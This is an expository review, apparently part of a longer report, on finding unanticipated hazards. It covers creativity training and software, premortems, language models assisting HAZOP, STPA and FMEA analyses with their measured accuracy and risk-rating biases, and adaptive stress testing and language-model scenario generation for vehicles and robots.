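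But studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published than those that don't. Studies of creativity training are especially prone to this bias, because most are small and some come from people who sell the course. The studies in Scott and colleagues' review averaged only 60 participants. Sio and Lortie-Forgues included 48 unpublished studies and used several statistical methods to correct for those still missing, which reduced the estimate to between 0.29 and 0.32. The average trained person would then score higher than about 62% of untrained people. Even this may be too high, since many of the studies had design weaknesses that probably inflated their results.

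In *Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults*, Haase, Hanel and Gronau also found an average of 0.53, and 0.66 for complex training courses. But Sio and Lortie-Forgues note that over half of the studies in that review tested something other than training, such as drugs.

So creativity training probably has a modest effect, but its size depends on what is measured. Many studies use tests of divergent thinking, which ask for as many different ideas as possible, such as uses for a brick, and score their number, variety and originality. Scott and colleagues found larger gains on such tests and on creative problem solving than in the creative products that people made. A hazard analyst also needs originality, but the scenarios have to be possible in a particular system. Judging that takes knowledge of the system, such as what happens when a relief valve freezes, which practice at listing uses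 for a brick may not provide.

Scott and colleagues found that the gains from training generalise across settings, but this doesn't settle whether training carries over to an unfamiliar system. If one course helped nurses solve nursing problems and another helped engineers solve engineering problems, the benefits would extend across settings even though neither group had become any better at the other's work. To show that a skill carries over, researchers would have to teach people in one area and test the same people in another.

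### Creativity software in a tractor factory

In *Evaluating Digital Creativity Support To Improve Health-and-Safety in a Manufacturing Plant* (2017), Maiden, Zachos and colleagues at City, University of London, tested software that applied creativity techniques to safety work. The test took place at a CNH Industrial plant near London that builds about 20,000 tractors a year. Workers there already used a small paper form to report dangers and suggest fixes, but they often suggested little more than that the danger should not occur. After someone left a metal bar on the production line, for example, the suggestion was that no parts should be left there.

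A worker typed a description of the danger into the software and could then choose from three sources of ideas. One inserted words from the description into 85 general patterns for solving problems, another offered a random superhero, and the third searched more than 9,000 past reports for similar cases. In the researchers' example, a duckboard (a slatted wooden platform) had moved unexpectedly and someone had cut their head. The software suggested "deactivating the duckboard", which could lead to the idea of fitting it with a brake. Spider-Man's ability to sense danger could lead to the idea of an alarm that goes off when the board slips.

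Over 66 working days in 2015, 33 employees used the software to report 115 risks. Maiden and colleagues compared these reports with the paper forms that the same employees had filled in a year earlier. Four risk analysts from the parent group rated 20 fixes from each period on scales from 1 to 7. *Establishing Digital Creativity Support in Non-Creative Work Environments* (Maiden, Zachos and colleagues, 2017) describes a later trial of a simplified version, whose results are in the last column below.

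| | Paper, 2014 | Software, 2015 | Simplified software, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks reported | 119 | 115 | 370 |
| Average words describing the risk | 14.1 | 15.2 | 7.8 |
| Average words describing the fix | 5.6 | 29.8 | 11.2 |
| Median usefulness of the fix | 3.5 | 5 | Not rated |
| Median novelty of the fix | 2.5 | 4 | Not rated |

In 2015, the analysts clearly preferred the fixes the software suggested. After an operator trapped his fingers while pulling an exhaust pipe out of a metal bin, for instance, the suggestions included lifting the pipes out with a hoist and changing how they were delivered, both better than telling the operator to be careful.

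Some of the improvement has other explanations. The software couldn't save a report without a fix, whereas 23 of the 119 paper forms had none. Over half of the new fixes also contained text written by the software, such as "make the pump more flexible", so the analysts were partly rating the software's words. Employees chose whether to use the software rather than being assigned to it at random, and those who used it may have been keener than they were a year before.

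The more basic limitation for unanticipated hazards is that the software offered ideas only after a worker had noticed a danger. It helped people fix known problems, but the trial didn't test whether it would help them discover unnoticed ones.

### What stays with a person?

The tractor factory also provides a rough, accidental test of whether people learned anything that lasted. Before the 2016 trial, the safety team removed the superheroes, which few people had used, and the most popular technique, which built ideas from the description of the new risk. If using that technique for months had taught the workers to think more widely, their suggestions should have stayed fairly rich without it.

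There is little sign that people kept the habit once the prompt was gone. The average fix fell to 11.2 words, close to the 12 words that people had written in 2015 when they used none of the techniques. Of the 527 separate ideas in the 2016 reports, 330 were identical to at least one other, and "Put a check in place" appeared in 18 fixes. The comparison is loose, because more than twice as many people used the new version and the most skilled users had less time for it.

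The prompt itself was not always welcome either. Workers used the remaining technique as the designers had intended for only 36.5% of the risks. One Italian plant declined the software because the plant's rules required an analysis of causes before anyone chose a fix. Another held it back for a redesign, partly because managers feared that workers would find some of the suggestions frivolous. The automatic translation had turned "place the object in a vacuum" into advice to put it in a vacuum cleaner, which probably made the software harder to accept.

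The cadets' experiment is also a poor guide to lasting skill. Each team alternated between the premortem and its usual method, so any lasting skill it gained from the premortem would also have improved its later runs with the usual method, making the premortem look less effective. This design measures the part of the benefit that disappears when a team stops using the premortem.

A short lesson can at least help people think of hazards beyond the examples they have just seen. In *Using reasoned imagination to learn about cascading hazards*, Mignan, Scolobig and Sauron (2016) gave secondary school science teachers a presentation on disasters that set off other disasters. The teachers then filled in a blank grid of 16 natural, technological and economic perils to show which could cause which. They proposed some scientifically plausible links that the presentation hadn't mentioned and nobody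 had ever observed.

To make these links, the teachers only had to combine perils that the grid supplied. They also filled in the grid straight after the presentation. There was no similar group that received only the blank grid, so it is hard to say how much the links came from the lesson and how much from having 240 boxes to think about.

People can certainly take the procedure to an unfamiliar system, since the premortem helped the cadets with challenges that were new to them. But the results depend on what its users know. An engineer from Savannah River who joined the hospital's robot project could run a good premortem and might write "staff not trained", but it would probably take a night nurse to write about the curtains. The experiments on extending fault trees support this, because listing more causes helped people who knew the subject and could mislead those who didn't.

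To show that training improves imagination itself, an experimenter would have to teach people on one system, wait several weeks, and then have them analyse a different system without reminding them of the method. Their hazard lists would have to be better than those of equally knowledgeable people who had not taken the course. Savannah River doesn't need this evidence to use premortems. One takes about three hours there, so the site can run one early in each project rather than rely on what people remember from the last.

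## Can language models find hazards that human analysts miss?

Engineers began trying to automate HAZOP in the 1970s, soon after the method appeared. *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) reports that after more than 30 years of use, these programs had not replaced manual studies, but that combining a program with a team significantly improved the quality of the analysis and saved some effort.

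### Programs that follow rules

*Fluid property reasoning in knowledge-based hazard identification* (Heino, 1999) describes how these programs work. An engineer enters a description of the plant's equipment, how it connects, and the fluids inside. The program looks up each item in a library of general models, which specify how a typical pump or tank behaves when something goes wrong. It then traces the effects through the plant. It might report that a blocked pipe will stop the flow and make the vessel upstream overflow.

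Industry didn't adopt them. A 1997 catalogue listed 77 software packages for reliability and risk analysis, and none automated HAZOP. Heino mainly blames the results, which were too often wrong or incomplete, but also the work of entering the data.

The general models typically left out the chemistry. In 1989, at Jonova in Lithuania, ammonia at 10°C entered a tank that held ammonia at −33°C. The warmer liquid formed a layer at the bottom, then rose suddenly to the surface, and the resulting jump in pressure ruptured the tank. A program that considers only tanks, pipes and flows can't find this hazard. Heino added rules about the properties of fluids and found that they helped. But more detailed rules take more work to write and require engineers to enter more data about each plant.

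A language model has learned from a huge amount of text about how things work and go wrong, and it accepts descriptions in ordinary words, so it doesn't need a hand-built library of pumps and tanks. Given the list of elements for the hospital robot, it could plausibly come up with the mopped floor, because plenty of text connects hospitals with mopping and mopping with slipping.

The drawback is that a language model can write a convincing scenario about a valve that doesn't exist, because nothing restricts it to equipment in the actual plant. A rule-based program can report a failed valve only if someone has entered that valve.

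### One pipeline, from description to review

Hong and colleagues tried their partly automated STPA on a seemingly harmless product, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails using data from a website. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as their assistant.

1. The model read a description of the chatbot and listed 20 groups with a stake in it, from hikers to local businesses.
2. It suggested what each group values, and the researchers turned these values into 145 possible losses.
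3. It listed conditions that could lead to each loss, which gave 1,159 hazards. It then merged similar ones, under human supervision, until 50 remained.
4. The chatbot had few safeguards to analyse, so the model proposed new ones, 10 to 15 per hazard. The researchers picked three hazards, chose among the proposals, and drew the resulting control structure.
5. For one control action, in which data scientists change the chatbot's underlying model or its instructions, GPT-4o worked through a checklist of ways the action could be unsafe. One was upgrading too early. In the matching loss scenario, the data scientists trust the new version's improvements and don't check how it works with the trail website.
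6. The researchers reviewed the results and revised the design. They realised that nothing ensured that the operator would look at the monitoring dashboard, or keep looking after too many notifications. So they added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms, and a monthly check-in with the operator.

Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

Hong and colleagues conclude that "many seemingly unanticipated issues can, in fact, be anticipated". Their main evidence is that the list contained hazards they wouldn't have thought of themselves, such as a chatbot that recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. But a mountain rescue volunteer would probably have readily mentioned dangerous conditions. The example shows that a model can give software developers knowledge that other people already have. This is valuable,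 since few software teams include a mountain rescuer, but it is a weaker result than finding hazards that nobody had thought of.

The claim also rests on a single worked example. No safety experts analysed the same chatbot for comparison, and nobody checked the list against later incidents. A hazard can still be missed on a list of 1,159. The researchers took three hazards further (poor personalisation, the lack of a central dashboard, and the lack of a way to withdraw consent), but they didn't pursue the dangerous trails. This doesn't show bad judgement, because they were only illustrating a method, but a real team could overlook a hazard that kills a hiker in the same way.

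### How many of the hazards are right?

Early results were poor. When Diemert and Weber tested ChatGPT on hazard analysis in 2023, fewer than half of its answers were correct, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. Qi, Zhao and colleagues also tested ChatGPT that year, applying STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. In *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, published in 2025, they found ChatGPT too unreliable to use without human intervention, but thought it might outperform human experts if people designed the collaboration carefully.

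The 2025 framework appeared to do much better. Its developers gave GPT-4o a diagram of the controls for an aircraft's wheel brakes, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then sorted the results.

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
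| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The useful share in the second row is too high. The list of hazards in the prompt included some from other systems, such as a satellite that can't collect scientific data. The model wrote 22 of its 50 loss scenarios about these hazards, and the annotators rated all 22 useful, even though a satellite's communication error is irrelevant to someone designing aircraft brakes. If those 22 don't count as useful, the share falls from 98% to 54%.

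Some of the relevant scenarios added little. For the hazard that an aircraft leaves its taxiway, the model suggested that an error in the taxiing system makes the aircraft leave its taxiway. The test had no human baseline or count of repeats. Its example came from the STPA Handbook, which the model may have seen in training.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, the same piping diagram and prompt, and had each write entire HAZOP worksheets. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to an expert-prepared worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Presumably a worksheet can have the right terms in the right columns and still connect causes to the wrong consequences.

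Gemini produced the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the study, about 22 of those would be invalid, and a reviewer would have to find them. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, so the main expense is the reviewer's time. The suggested safeguards were mostly procedures, which tend to protect people less reliably than changes to the equipment.

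Models also had trouble carrying an analysis from one step to the next. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second systems-based method without help. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up properly on its own earlier answers. Failing to follow up is a serious problem when using STPA because each step builds on the one before.

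Newer models may well get more of the analysis right, but an expert would still learn nothing new from a model that perfectly reproduced the expert's own worksheet.

### Are any of them new to the experts?

The best evidence comes from cancer treatment. The Radiation Planning Assistant, developed at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, automatically outlines the relevant parts of a patient's scan and plans the radiation. Experts had already analysed it twice with FMEA, listing 68 possible failures in one part of the system and later 290 across the whole workflow.

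In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) then looked for failures that these analyses had missed. Their team included medical physicists, software developers and quality assurance engineers, all with at least three years' experience with the system. Each member questioned a language model in their own way. For example, one gave it the user manual, while others asked about particular risks such as data handling. Together they collected 190 candidate failures.

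The team rejected 44 of these (23%) as too vague, implausible or irrelevant, and another 67 (35%) as duplicates. The remaining 79 (42%) were usable and did not appear in either earlier analysis.

Most of the new failures were minor. The experts gave each one a risk priority number, the product of scores from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The average was 36, and only three exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. All three concerned people's responsibilities. In the worst, which scored 360, users assume that the software has done all the necessary checks and skip their own. In another, everyone leaves a check to somebody else, and in the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines.

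A model can usefully help find hazards in management and information, where Suokas and Pyy's evaluators expected formal methods to find only a third of the contributors. Nair and colleagues showed the highest-scoring failures to two groups of users in South Africa, who found the gaps in responsibility plausible. Their own clinics had safeguards, but they agreed people could become complacent if they believed the software had already checked everything.

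The highest-scoring failure may not be entirely new, though. One of the earlier analyses listed "necessary physics QA not performed", with too much trust in automation as the cause. Nair and colleagues treat the two failures as different because theirs comes from confusion about roles. But users who assume the software will catch every error are also trusting it too much, so a stricter judge might count only two new high-risk failures.

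It is also hard to tell how much the models contributed. The people using them were experts who kept refining their prompts, and experts who spend several more hours on a system may find new failures even without a model. The study had no comparison group that spent the same amount of time working without models, so it cannot separate the two effects.

### Finding the hazard that matters

In the radiotherapy study, the models' scores for the 79 new failures differed greatly from the experts'. If a team asks a model to rank a long list of candidates, the ranking may therefore differ from the one experts would give.

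| Average score | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Likelihood | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Difficulty of detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Risk priority number | 110 | 36 |

The models rated the typical failure about three times as risky as the experts did. A ranking does little to help a team decide where to start if everything on it looks urgent.

Newer models have also struggled to rate risks. Wu and colleagues collected 3,000 cases in which certified engineers had analysed the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, in different traffic situations. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most were very good at naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing the hazardous event and its causes was only 0.2 out of 1.

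The models often left out the details that made a situation dangerous. In one case, the engineers described a car that accelerates downhill and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle ahead. This is broadly correct, but it omits the slope and the distance, which help determine whether a driver could stop in time.

Wu and colleagues then asked the models for the safety level that ISO 26262 would assign, which depends on severity, exposure and how easily the driver could avoid harm. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which weights rare and common levels equally and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.261. A few simple rules, such as treating any collision with a pedestrian as severe, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

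Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share of cases they wrongly placed in the lowest category, which requires no special safety measures, from 14.9% to 41.0%. Unlike the radiotherapy models, which exaggerated many risks, these models underrated many that engineers took seriously. A team can't safely let either kind of model decide which hazards people don't need to review.

Heino described a similar problem with rule-based programs. An experienced HAZOP leader steers the team away from uninteresting possibilities, but a program lists them all, and people stop reading if too few are relevant. Merging similar entries shortens the list but loses detail. One of Hong and colleagues' 50 merged hazards covers both ecologically sensitive areas and dangerous conditions. The first could mean a trail that harms nesting birds and the second a thunderstorm that harms hikers, so a team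 would need to separate them again before addressing either.

### Sources, slots and critics

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 papers, lists other recurring faults, including duplicates, generic entries and missed rare hazards. Most of the systems people have built rely mainly on careful prompts. Fifteen of the papers instead focus on retrieving relevant documents for the model to use, and eight on knowledge graphs, which store explicit links between components, causes and hazards. Some developers divide the analysis into smaller tasks or have a second model criticise the first one's output.

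Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose linking every generated hazard to the documents that support it. For an infusion pump, the hazard of a delayed alarm might link to the alarm's software requirement and an earlier complaint. This should help reviewers spot an invented component, because it won't appear in any drawing or specification. Their design flags weakly supported hazards for an expert instead of deleting them, so a real hazard that is missing from the documents can stay on the list. They haven't yet tested the design, but they sensibly suggest counting a longer list as an improvement only if the hazards are also better supported or easier to review.

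*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard analysis tool designed to prevent omissions. A language model first proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording and references to safety standards that may not exist. The tool can compare results from several models. It won't produce a finished PDF while errors remain unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding it.

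Tetteh and colleagues tested the tool's instructions on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as made-up citations. A set of 21 principles for hazard analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. This suggests developers should write specific instructions. But the researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rules, and no practising safety engineers independently scored the results.

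The experiment also didn't measure how many of the hazards were useful or new to experts. On three ordinary systems, including an infusion pump, the models listed between 45 (GPT-4o) and 183 (Claude Sonnet 4) unsafe control actions per system. Without an expert's analysis for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the longer list was insight rather than padding. Repeats are hard to count because the tool matches items by their shared words. This method found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement between models than comparing meanings did.

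Slots can't make up for something missing from the control structure. If the model leaves the cleaner out of the hospital robot's diagram, the software creates no slot for anything the cleaner does. Tetteh and colleagues saw a similar effect when the tool analysed its own design. Given a short description that omitted the comparison between models, the tool identified no hazards involving that comparison.

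### Objections to a safety argument

Language models can also criticise analyses that people have written. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, in which each claim rests on narrower claims or evidence. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. If the claim is that a drone has enough charge to complete its mission, one defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate.

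Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tested GPT-3.5 on two assurance cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from damage by its own beams, and one for a drone's battery. People had written 123 defeaters, or objections, for the two cases. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, without background on the system, and compared its objections with the human ones.

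In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched over a third. It missed 17 (14%) entirely, and had particular trouble with those that questioned an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts, but not the model, questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, because a similar one could make the system wrongly conclude that the beam was safe.

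When Gohar and Lutz asked for more objections about the drone, the model, which is now several generations old, produced five feasible ones that the analysts had missed. One was that the drone might use extra power by repeatedly dodging something, such as attacking birds. The claim about battery charge doesn't mention birds, so the model extended the description, using the already known fact that birds attack drones.

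Gohar and Lutz judged the new objections themselves, and they describe other suggestions as redundant or far-fetched. They don't say how many, so it's unclear how much work it takes to find a useful objection like the one about birds.

Later work has tried to automate more of the review. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores having language models review assurance cases. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to check objections written by a model. This could save experts time, but a classifier that learns from past judgements might reject a good objection because it is unusual.

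*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a way to decide which objections to a safety case to deal with first. It uses language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate how likely each objection is to hold. For a safety case about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, the models rated all but one of the objections highly likely to hold. The estimates varied little between runs, which the paper presents as a strength. But biased estimates can also be consistent, and when nearly all of them are high, they don't help engineers much in choosing where to begin.

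### Do models and people miss different things?

A model can be much worse than a team at finding hazards and still be worth using if it finds some that the team missed. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards and a team finds 80. One model finds 40 of those 80, and another finds 15 of the 20 that the team missed. The first model would score higher on an ordinary benchmark, but only the second would help the team, by cutting the number of missed hazards from 20 to 5.

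*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for this way of judging models. It suggests that people often miss hazards because they are tired, have limited attention or are used to things being slightly wrong, and that a model's errors are largely unrelated to these lapses. This is plausible for the dull, repetitive parts of a HAZOP, since a model doesn't get bored.

The argument is less convincing for gaps in knowledge, because models learn from what people have written and may share the blind spots of a whole profession. The collider example is another reason for caution, since the model accepted an assumption that the human analysts questioned. The FAA's analysts made a similar mistake when they assumed that hijackers would want to negotiate, and a model like this one might well have accepted that assumption too.

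A team should probably write down the hazards it can think of before reading the model's list, because a long, tidy list could make its gaps hard to notice, as the pruned fault trees did. This would also leave a record of which hazards came from the people and which from the model.

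## Can computers build unforeseen test situations for vehicles and robots?

To turn a listed hazard into a test for a car or robot, somebody has to decide details such as where a pedestrian stands, how fast everything moves, and what counts as a failure. Computers can make many of these decisions, and engineers were using them to do so years before language models could write hazard lists.

### Searching a space that people have defined

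A search program treats a scenario as a list of values. Hodge and colleagues write the list as θ and the system's safety margin as g. The program looks for values of θ that make g negative, which means the system has broken a safety requirement.

Suppose that for the hospital robot, θ has just two values. One is the distance d, in metres, at which a person comes into the scanner's view. The other is the speed w, in metres per second, at which that person walks towards the robot. The robot moves at 1 metre per second and needs one second to brake, so it travels another half a metre. The person walks w metres in the same second. The gap left when the robot stops is

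g = d − 0.5 − w

A person who appears 5 metres away and walks at 1 metre per second is still 3.5 metres from the robot when it stops. Someone who appears 2 metres away and walks at 1.8 metres per second collides with it, because g is −0.3.

The simplest search is random sampling, or Monte Carlo testing, in which the program draws pairs of values at random and simulates each one. Suppose both values follow bell curves, with people appearing 5 metres away on average (standard deviation 1 metre) and walking at an average of 1 metre per second (standard deviation 0.5 metres per second). Random sampling would then need more than a thousand runs, on average, to produce one collision. A guided search finds a collision faster by checking which changes reduce g and making more of them.

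If the search uses only g, though, it may end with a person who appears 10 centimetres in front of the robot at full walking pace. That doesn't help anyone design a better robot, so engineers often want the most likely failure instead. In this example, it is a person who appears 2.2 metres away and walks at 1.7 metres per second.

However long the search runs, it can only return a pair of numbers, a distance and a walking speed. On a freshly mopped floor, the robot might need two seconds and a metre to stop, which changes the margin to d − 1 − 2w. If a person appears 4 metres away and walks at 1.6 metres per second, the margin is 1.9 metres on a dry floor but −0.2 metres on the wet one. The search would mark this pair as safe because it assumes a dry floor. An engineer would have to add the floor's grip as a third value, and the search would then cover wet floors more thoroughly than any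 team could.

### Finding the likeliest failure

Real drives and flights last for many time steps, and something can go slightly wrong at each one. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A disturbance can be a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's manoeuvre. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any software to avoid the crash. A search that accepted any crash might return mostly unavoidable ones like this.

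The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Here the program plays the adversary. It chooses the disturbances, and the system under test has to cope with them. The reward has three parts:

- At each time step, the adversary receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. For probabilities, this number is never above zero, and it falls as the disturbance becomes less likely.
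- If the run ends without a failure, the adversary pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as how far apart two aircraft passed. This tells it which harmless runs came close.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed reward.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary learns to prefer likely sequences. Suppose one failure needs two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs one with a probability of 0.5 and one with a probability of 0.001. The two sequences have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0005. Their logarithms add up to about −4.6 and −7.6, so the adversary gets a higher reward for the first.

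Engineers can search for failures without seeing inside the system. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision, using only the finished program, which hid its internal state. Their search program chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and replaying those seeds reproduced the same near-collision. They reported their findings to the developers while ACAS X was still being developed. They also built a version that runs two systems side by side and rewards the search program for finding failures that occur in only one of them, which can reveal whether an update introduced a new fault.

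Because the reward is fixed, the adversary gets as much for a scraped bumper as for a fatal crash. Once it has found any failure, it looks only for more likely ones, so it may choose the scrape over the crash. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the system is safe. Methods that exhaustively check a mathematical model can prove that the model is safe, but Lee and colleagues note that these methods are hard to apply to large systems.

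### A commercial truck

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method, previously used on aircraft, to a simulated car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. For years, researchers tried such searches almost only on simple driving software, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two of them to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck.

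In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In randomly sampled runs, a simple driver model crashed 40.1% of the time, while the commercial software had no crashes in 2,000 runs.

The second search method generated sequences of position errors with a diffusion model, a type of AI system best known for producing images. In each round, the researchers kept the 30% of sequences that brought the two vehicles closest together and retrained the model on them.

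| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

Both searches had another 1,000 training runs before these tests, but they still clearly beat random sampling. About nine hours of training were enough here, although Hodge and colleagues object that reinforcement learning requires millions of rounds.

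The last column shows that the diffusion model's failures were far likelier than those from adaptive stress testing, although that method is supposed to find the likeliest ones. One probable reason is that Warner and colleagues imposed a large penalty for every run without a collision, which can reward the adversary for causing a crash with very unlikely errors. When they tried smaller penalties, the errors became likelier but fewer runs ended in a crash. The adversary's crashes also tended to follow one pattern, while the diffusion model's were more varied. An engineer who compared the methods only by number of crashes would choose adaptive stress testing and might learn about only one weakness.

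Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have avoided the nine collisions the diffusion model produced. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to stop in time. They attributed the other five to the planning software, so those are more useful to its developers.

The researchers then looked for patterns in the adversary's crashes, which fell into three groups. Errors in the distance along the road mattered more than errors to the side. The adversary also caused a crash in every run when the researchers moved the other vehicle's cut-in point by five metres in either direction. This suggests that the weakness was somewhat general and did not depend on one unlucky combination of numbers.

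The 94.6% is not an estimate of how often real trucks will crash, because the errors came from an assumed upper limit on sensor inaccuracy, not from measurements of real sensors. All the failures are also variations of one scene. The search can make the sensors misplace the other vehicle in countless ways, but it can't add a new event, such as a ladder falling off that vehicle's roof.

### Language models that write scenes

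A person has to write the description before a search can begin. A language model can start from ordinary words, and its training text includes accounts of ladders falling off vehicles. Typically, the model converts a written scene into code or a structured list of objects and positions. A program then checks the format, and a simulator runs the result.

Hodge and colleagues describe several systems that produce test scenes. One builds dangerous scenes from crash reports and road diagrams. Another, SERA, finds patterns in the records of a system's failures and retrieves matching scenes from an existing library. A third converts a written operational design domain (the conditions a vehicle is designed to operate in) into scenes for the driving simulator CARLA. A second language model then repairs those scenes using known simulation errors. People may still need to make small adjustments or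 compensate for objects the simulator lacks.

The source material limits what each system can produce. Crash reports cover only past accidents, and a library contains only scenes that somebody has already built. The third system has more freedom, since a language model could well write the scene of the toppled toilet with someone inside, but the simulator would need a suitable cabin. If the engineers had to use a plain box instead, the car would face an ordinary obstacle and the test would no longer serve its purpose.

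### The York experiment

Hodge and colleagues, at the University of York, built a system that writes scenarios, runs them and learns from the results without human help. It needs only a laptop with a good graphics card, so a small company can use it without sending private safety data to anyone else.

The system under test is a simulated robot in a round room with numbered tiles along the wall. The robot must visit the tiles in order without hitting obstacles. Its sensor has seven beams and doesn't cover the area behind it. Each room has five fixed obstacles, and a scenario adds 1 to 10 more and 1 to 20 tiles. The loop works like this:

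1. A language model (Qwen3-Coder) reads descriptions of the room, the robot, the safety requirements and the task, and proposes four scenarios at a time. Larger batches led to formatting errors.
2. A different model (Nemotron 3) criticises each proposal. When the researchers had Qwen criticise its own work, they saw signs of confirmation bias.
3. Qwen revises the scenario, and ordinary software checks the format.
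4. The simulator runs the scenario 50 times, because the robot's choices are partly random.
5. If the robot fails at least 5 of the 50 runs, has more than 24 collisions, or visits less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the system asks Qwen for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it shows Qwen a list of recent scenarios and asks for something they don't cover.

The researchers compared this system with two random generators. The first added 1 to 10 obstacles, and the second added at least 5. Each method produced 512 scenarios, which made 25,600 runs per method. The robot failed 18.0% of the runs from the first random generator and 20.4% from the second. It failed and collided with obstacles more often in the language model's scenarios.

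A failure here means the robot ran out of time or visited a wrong tile. A collision doesn't end the run, so the robot could bump into several obstacles and still succeed. The failure rate therefore measures how hard the task was, which isn't quite the same as how dangerous it was.

The robot earns a point for each correct tile and loses one for a collision or a wrong tile, with a tiny deduction for every step. These are the language model's three lowest-scoring scenarios and its highest-scoring one, with the last three columns counted over 50 runs:

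| Scenario | Average reward | Average steps | Collisions | Timeouts | Wrong tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cluster near the start, revised | −105.8 | 3,802 | 89 | 15 | 7 |
| Dense cluster near the start | −42.9 | 2,674 | 144 | 2 | 5 |
| Fewer obstacles near the centre | −40.2 | 2,536 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Direct routes blocked | 19.6 | 1,118 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows a perfect score. Twenty tiles earn 20 points, and 1,118 steps subtract about 0.4. The score in the top row is harder to explain, because 89 collisions in 50 runs is fewer than two per run. Presumably the robot keeps losing points while it stays pressed against an obstacle.

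The first two rows also show why a team needs the simulation and can't rely on the written description alone. In the revised version, Qwen had removed some obstacles near the start, and according to the description, there would be fewer crashes and better reliability. Collisions did fall, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs instead of 2 and scored much worse.

Hodge and colleagues were surprised that rewards were generally higher in the language model's scenarios than in the random ones, apart from a few very low scores. They suspect that Qwen sometimes made a difficult layout easy while revising it. A simpler explanation may be the number of tiles. Qwen usually chose 20, the maximum, so a successful run earned nearly 20 points. Random scenarios had about half as many tiles on average, so even a flawless run usually earned much less.

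The same habit makes it hard to attribute the higher failure rate in the model's tests to clever design. Qwen also usually added the maximum of 10 obstacles, and occasionally broke the rules by adding more. More tiles and obstacles give the robot more chances to fail. A fairer comparison would include a random generator that always used 20 tiles and 10 obstacles. If the language model still caused more failures, the difference would be due to how it arranged the tiles and obstacles.

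The arrangements may matter, because Hodge and colleagues watched some of the scenarios and saw circles, arcs, diamonds, T-junctions and blocking lines, which random placement would rarely produce. But the random generators covered the room more evenly, and the researchers recommend using both methods.

### Did the language model extend anything?

Every valid scenario in the York experiment consists of obstacles and tiles in a round room, so none is an extension. A wall of obstacles may be new to the robot and may reveal a real weakness, but it is still specified by a list of positions and sizes.

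The idea of a wall came partly from the researchers' instructions, which asked for complex obstacle patterns and walls. The researchers also give "dense obstacle clusters" as an example of what a prompt can request, and the two lowest-scoring scenarios were dense clusters. The model turned a general suggestion into specific coordinates, which is useful but doesn't amount to discovering a new kind of hazard.

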